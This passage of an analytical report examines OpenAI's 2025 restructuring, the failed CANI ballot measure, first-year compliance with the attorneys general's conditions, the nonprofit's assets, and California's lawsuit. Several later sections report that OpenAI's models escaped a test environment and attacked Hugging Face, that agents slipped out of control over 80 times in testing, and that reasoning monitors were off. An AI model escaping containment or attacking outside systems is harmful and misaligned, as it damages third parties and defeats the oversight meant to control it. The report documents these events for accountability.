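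Nonprofit directors would also have faced personal liability. If the company acted against the mission and a director had not used the nonprofit's powers to prevent it, a court would have presumed the director was at fault. The director could then have had to pay damages and return their pay from both organizations, neither of which could have reimbursed them. This would have given directors a strong reason to use their vetoes, but it might also have made it hard to recruit competent directors.

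#### Permission to build more capable AI

Ramarao defined "safety and security" in the measure to include protection from job losses, fair distribution of economic benefits, privacy, equity, environmental sustainability and the prevention of concentrated power. The definition also covered anything else necessary to achieve the mission, so it had no real limit. In the measure, the phrase would have guided the state board's standards and its decisions on new AI systems, whereas in the October agreements it determines when the company's directors must ignore profit.

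Those decisions could have affected OpenAI more than anything else in the measure. The company would have needed the board's approval before training significantly more capable systems, deploying new capabilities, reaching substantially larger populations or acquiring much more computing power. The board would normally have had 90 days to decide, but could have taken longer. Expanding without approval could have cost OpenAI up to $10 million per violation plus any commercial benefit it gained. In an emergency, the board could have ordered the company to suspend a technology for ten days, after which the suspension would have needed a court's support.

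OpenAI would have faced delays even before the board existed, because it would have had to give the state 90 days' notice of each material expansion until the first regulations were in place. If voters had approved the measure in November 2026, this requirement could have lasted until about August 2028 under the measure's timetable.

Anthropic and xAI would not have needed such approval, because neither began as a charity and California's legal claim was over charitable property. As AI safety policy, however, it makes little sense to review one developer's models but not equally capable ones from other companies. Slowing OpenAI down would also have helped its competitors, who might care less about safety.

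#### The recapture fee

The measure's largest financial threat was a "Charitable Asset Recapture Fee". OpenAI would have owed it if, for example, the nonprofit gave up control without a court's approval, the company failed to correct a material breach of its agreement with Bonta, or the company lost the board's annual certification for more than a year.

The fee would have been the highest of three amounts: the market value of all the charitable assets, the value of the nonprofit's equity and control rights, or a sum named in the agreement with the Attorney General. At the October 2025 valuation, the nonprofit's equity alone would have made the fee at least about $130 billion. The money would have gone to a state fund for charitable purposes in line with OpenAI's original mission.

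California probably could not have collected the fee from OpenAI. The measure treated the fee as a condition that a company accepts in its agreement with the Attorney General, and OpenAI had already signed an agreement that did not include it. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, since they specified that the act would still apply to future conversions if a court refused to apply it to past ones.

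### Cost, legal doubts and the missing signatures

California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the measure would probably cost the state between a few million and tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly low hundreds of millions. Fees and penalties would generally have covered this, although the state might have had to spend up to tens of millions first. The office warned that companies might change their operations in response, which could affect tax revenue. It also said it was unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow every provision. It did not name any, but applying the recapture fee to an agreement already signed would be an obvious one to challenge in court.

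CANI seems to have learned from AB 501 that legislators could rewrite its proposals. Under the amended text, the legislature could have strengthened the act by a simple majority and made ordinary amendments by a two-thirds vote, but it could not have removed the main protections on its own.

The campaign could begin collecting signatures on 4 February 2026 and had until 3 August to submit 546,651 from registered voters, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). That number is 5% of the votes cast for governor in 2022. The practical deadline for the November 2026 ballot was much earlier, because the state had to finish verifying signatures by 25 June. It advised campaigns to submit them by 17 April if they wanted officials to check only a random sample. To meet the April date, CANI would have needed about 7,600 valid signatures a day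 for 72 days.

On 14 August, the state elections analyst Joan Hackeling told county officials that the petition had failed (*County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26212*, 2026). Even counting invalid signatures, the total submitted across all counties was below the required number. Hackeling did not give the total, so it is unclear how far short the campaign fell.

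## What did the opposition achieve, and have the conditions held?

CANI's measure failed, but by then OpenAI had accepted a restructuring very different from the one it proposed in December 2024. The Attorneys General probably did the most to bring this about, with help from several groups of critics. There is little sign that CANI made a difference. In the first year, OpenAI met most of the conditions that outsiders can easily check, but it is much less clear that the nonprofit oversees the company well.

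### Who can claim the credit?

OpenAI credited civic leaders and the Attorneys General with its May 2025 reversal. In October it said it had completed the restructuring after nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" with both offices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Bonta described the same talks in stronger terms, as "extensive negotiations" in which his office "secured concessions", in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

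The Attorneys General have the strongest claim to credit for the October terms. Between May and October, OpenAI accepted a clause that both offices had made a condition, which puts the mission first on safety and security. OpenAI was in a weak position to refuse because either office could have gone to court while investors' deadlines approached. Not For Private Gain had asked for a broader clause of this kind in May, so it may have supplied the idea.

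In the press release *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (Economic Security Project, 2026), EyesOnOpenAI calls itself "one of the driving forces" behind Bonta's investigation, which it says led to the reversal. The dates only partly support this. Bonta's office was already questioning OpenAI in December 2024, four months before the coalition's petition, but coalition members may have pressed him earlier. CalMatters reported in October 2025 that they had been making their case for more than a year (also published by LAist as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*). The coalition did not get its central demand, the transfer of the charitable assets to an independent nonprofit.

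Musk may have had more influence than OpenAI admits, though probably not through the courts. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring and offered only an early trial. Musk's influence more likely came from his $97.4 billion bid in February. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering new powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover, as Not For Private Gain noted in its assessment of the deal. The report came weeks before CANI's bill and about two months before the petition and the open letter to the Attorneys General. OpenAI was therefore already considering one part of its May plan for reasons largely unrelated to its charitable purpose.

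The same powers protect the nonprofit's directors from Microsoft and other large shareholders. Not For Private Gain warned that if most of those directors are loyal mainly to the company, that protection will be the main effect of nonprofit control.

Musk's bid may also have increased the stake the nonprofit received. In January 2025, the nonprofit was reportedly going to get a stake worth about $30 billion, or 9–19% of the company. Musk then offered more than three times that amount, and the nonprofit ended up with 26%. The Attorneys General were also examining the terms, so the bid was at most one reason for the increase.

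The case that CANI influenced the outcome is much weaker. AB 501 contained the language against OpenAI's plan for only ten days, and Papan removed that language a month before the reversal. The ballot measure came after the October agreements, so it cannot have affected them. OpenAI had noticed CANI, since its lawyer was asking about the group's funders days before the reversal, but it also targeted many other critics. When Not For Private Gain thanked those who had improved the outcome, it named EyesOnOpenAI, former employees and the Attorneys General, but not CANI. At most, the bill briefly added to the political pressure on OpenAI.

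### Verdicts on the deal

Not For Private Gain judged the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the December proposal. It considered the nonprofit's approval rights over safety and security the most important gain. In its view, OpenAI could still build AGI for everyone's benefit but had lost some of the guardrails that kept it from doing otherwise. The group especially regretted the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, though it acknowledged that this right would be hard to combine with a stock market listing.

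Public Citizen rejected the deal altogether. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He argued in *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'* that the business had instead influenced the nonprofit since Altman's return in 2023. He predicted that the nonprofit would behave like a corporate foundation, doing some good work that also served the company, and that its votes would shield management from other shareholders. Weissman wanted the Attorneys General to dissolve the nonprofit and give its wealth to new charities.

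Dissolving the nonprofit makes sense if it will never use its powers. But if there is a reasonable chance that it will, dissolving it would remove the one body that can halt a release for the sake of the mission. Public Citizen and Not For Private Gain disagree mainly about this, and the answer depends on how the nonprofit behaves.

EyesOnOpenAI objected most to the shared directors. Judith Bell also told CalMatters that other startups might copy the arrangement to avoid taxes. Orson Aguilar, who heads LatinoProsperity, said the business still influenced the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it.

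OpenAI's defense is partly financial. Taylor argued that the more the company succeeds, the more money the nonprofit will have for charity. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, some observers compare the arrangement to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls a large pharmaceutical business and uses its stake to fund research. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board. Taylor's argument also does not address the worry that a charity whose wealth depends on one company will hesitate to slow it down.

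Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was more open-minded. He told CalMatters that the deal was meant to give the nonprofit's safety committee a "pretty active role", but that much would depend on who its members were and how close they were to OpenAI.

### How the safety committee has used its powers

Weissman's position became harder to defend in May 2026, when the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit. Kolter said the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging in a review of OpenAI's compliance. But the public does not know when or why the committee requested the delays. The committee was already operating in 2024, so some of them may have come before the October agreements.

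The nonprofit's oversight faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Not For Private Gain concluded that the attack was probably foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests weeks earlier but advised that stopping them "was not required". The company's systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing its investigation but has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier failures.

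The attack also showed that the committee's best-known power, halting a release, cannot prevent harm that a model causes before it is released. The SSC also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but to use it the committee has to learn what is going wrong inside the company.

This takes staff, but the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark is weaker evidence of neglect than the group suggests. It is still an odd description of a charity with a veto over safety decisions.

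OpenAI's written safety rules were also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, which explains how the company decides whether a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, yet in September 2026 it still did not reflect the committee's power to stop a release. It also set no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, although OpenAI had by then put its Astra model in that category for cyber operations. The company had paused some of Astra's training and evaluation, and in August it announced that it would update the framework. Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI for this but objected that the company was writing the rules after it needed them.

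In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to comply with California and European Union law. Violating it can bring penalties under California's AI safety law, SB 53, but the framework mostly covers models in use outside the company. It might not have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### The other conditions after a year

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on twenty commitments in early September 2026.

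| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; Class N control; unchanged mission; published Charter; SSC's power to require mitigation |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Duties of nonprofit directors; charitable assets in California; nonprofit's consent to major changes; SSC's approval right; Kolter's observer role; meetings with the Attorneys General; advance notice; director training |
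| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety and security; resources for the nonprofit; independent majority on the company's board |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director; first annual report |

The group presumed that the company had kept eight commitments because it had no public sign of a breach. This is a weak test because the relevant contracts and meetings are private. The three potential breaches are also matters of judgment. For example, the certificate contains the mission-only clause, but the July attack made the group doubt that the company was following it.

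OpenAI settled one of the open items on 9 September, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board but not the company's, as the OpenAI Foundation announced. EyesOnOpenAI's October review of the first year, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), complained that the appointment came at the last minute and "just barely" met the requirement. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI still had about seven weeks left when he joined. The report's other complaint is stronger, because only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors now do not also sit on the company's board. CANI's measure would have required at least nine independent directors on a board of that size.

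The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards. They also run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, so adding them did little to make the boards more independent.

The *OpenAI Report Card* was less careful in its claims about safety. It accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring and of dissolving four safety teams "since" then. But by its own account the teams were closed over about two years, so at least some closures came before the October agreements. Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of OpenAI, counted the mission as unchanged since the restructuring.

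OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission by early September. Because the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain called for the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety or security decision, how the SSC has used its authority, and how OpenAI would carry out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it instead.

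### The nonprofit's wealth and spending

The nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. In its tax filing, it valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, up from about $14 million a year earlier. The New York Times obtained the filing and reported on it in December 2026, and Slashdot excerpted the article in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

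About $140.2 billion of this was equity in the company, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, describes these rights as warrants, so the $26.8 billion is probably an estimate of what the warrant from the October deal was worth at that point.

The nonprofit gave away about $41 million in 2025, about 0.025% of its year-end assets. Don Howard, president of the James Irvine Foundation, called the first grants "embarrassingly small". Giving has since sped up. In March 2026 the nonprofit said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to IT之家. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million of these grants, for 163 community nonprofits.

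Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of the nonprofit's assets. US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. But the foundation is legally a public charity and has no such minimum. Its assets are mainly shares in a private company, which are hard to sell quickly, though a stock market listing would make that easier.

The nonprofit was also slow to hire. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain nevertheless praised the nonprofit for choosing Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, to lead its work on making society more resilient to AI, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced grantmaker, to lead its health program.

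Some evidence supports Weissman's prediction that the nonprofit would serve the company's interests. In June the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seem to have paid for their partnerships with corporate money, so Not For Private Gain asked whether the nonprofit was paying for something the company should have paid for. The question is reasonable, but one grant is not enough to show that the nonprofit routinely serves the company's interests.

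### Musk's defeat and the evidence from his trial

Musk had sought $134 billion in damages. In May 2026 a jury rejected his case because he had waited too long to sue, according to Russell, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's stock market listing but did not vindicate the restructuring.

Other critics also used evidence from the trial. On 6 May, before the verdict, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the October agreements. It cited messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that, in its view, raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of its governance. EyesOnOpenAI also suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. If true, this would be its most serious charge, because it would undermine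 his agreement not to object.

A second letter later that month concerned a contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo hold shares. OpenAI signed the $20 billion deal about two months after the October agreements, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. EyesOnOpenAI called it "evidence of self-dealing" and cited a California law on charities' transactions with their own directors. The legal argument may be hard to make, since the buyer was presumably the company, not the charity. But the contract strengthens the case against counting D'Angelo as an independent director.

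### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accused them of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about their precautions.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It does not seek to enforce the October memorandum, although Bonta filed it in the San Francisco court that would hear such a case. A breach of the memorandum might still help him show that OpenAI acted unfairly, but he could have brought much the same suit against a company that had never been a charity. He also sued the nonprofit, treating it as partly responsible for the failure it was supposed to prevent.

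The memorandum does not seem to have given Bonta the information he wanted, either. It provides for quarterly meetings, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company says it is isolating its tests more strictly and adding monitoring.

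Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants restitution and any profits from the alleged misconduct. But a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

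### The planned listing

Altman said in October 2025 that a stock market listing was "the most likely path" for OpenAI. By September 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially, and the press expected it to list in 2027 or sooner. Ten state attorneys general have asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings in connection with the listing, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

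The Class N stock should preserve the nonprofit's power to appoint directors after a listing. Not For Private Gain had identified no amendment to the certificate by September. It expressed less confidence about the SSC's approval right, which depends on an unpublished contract, and asked the company to confirm that this right would also survive.
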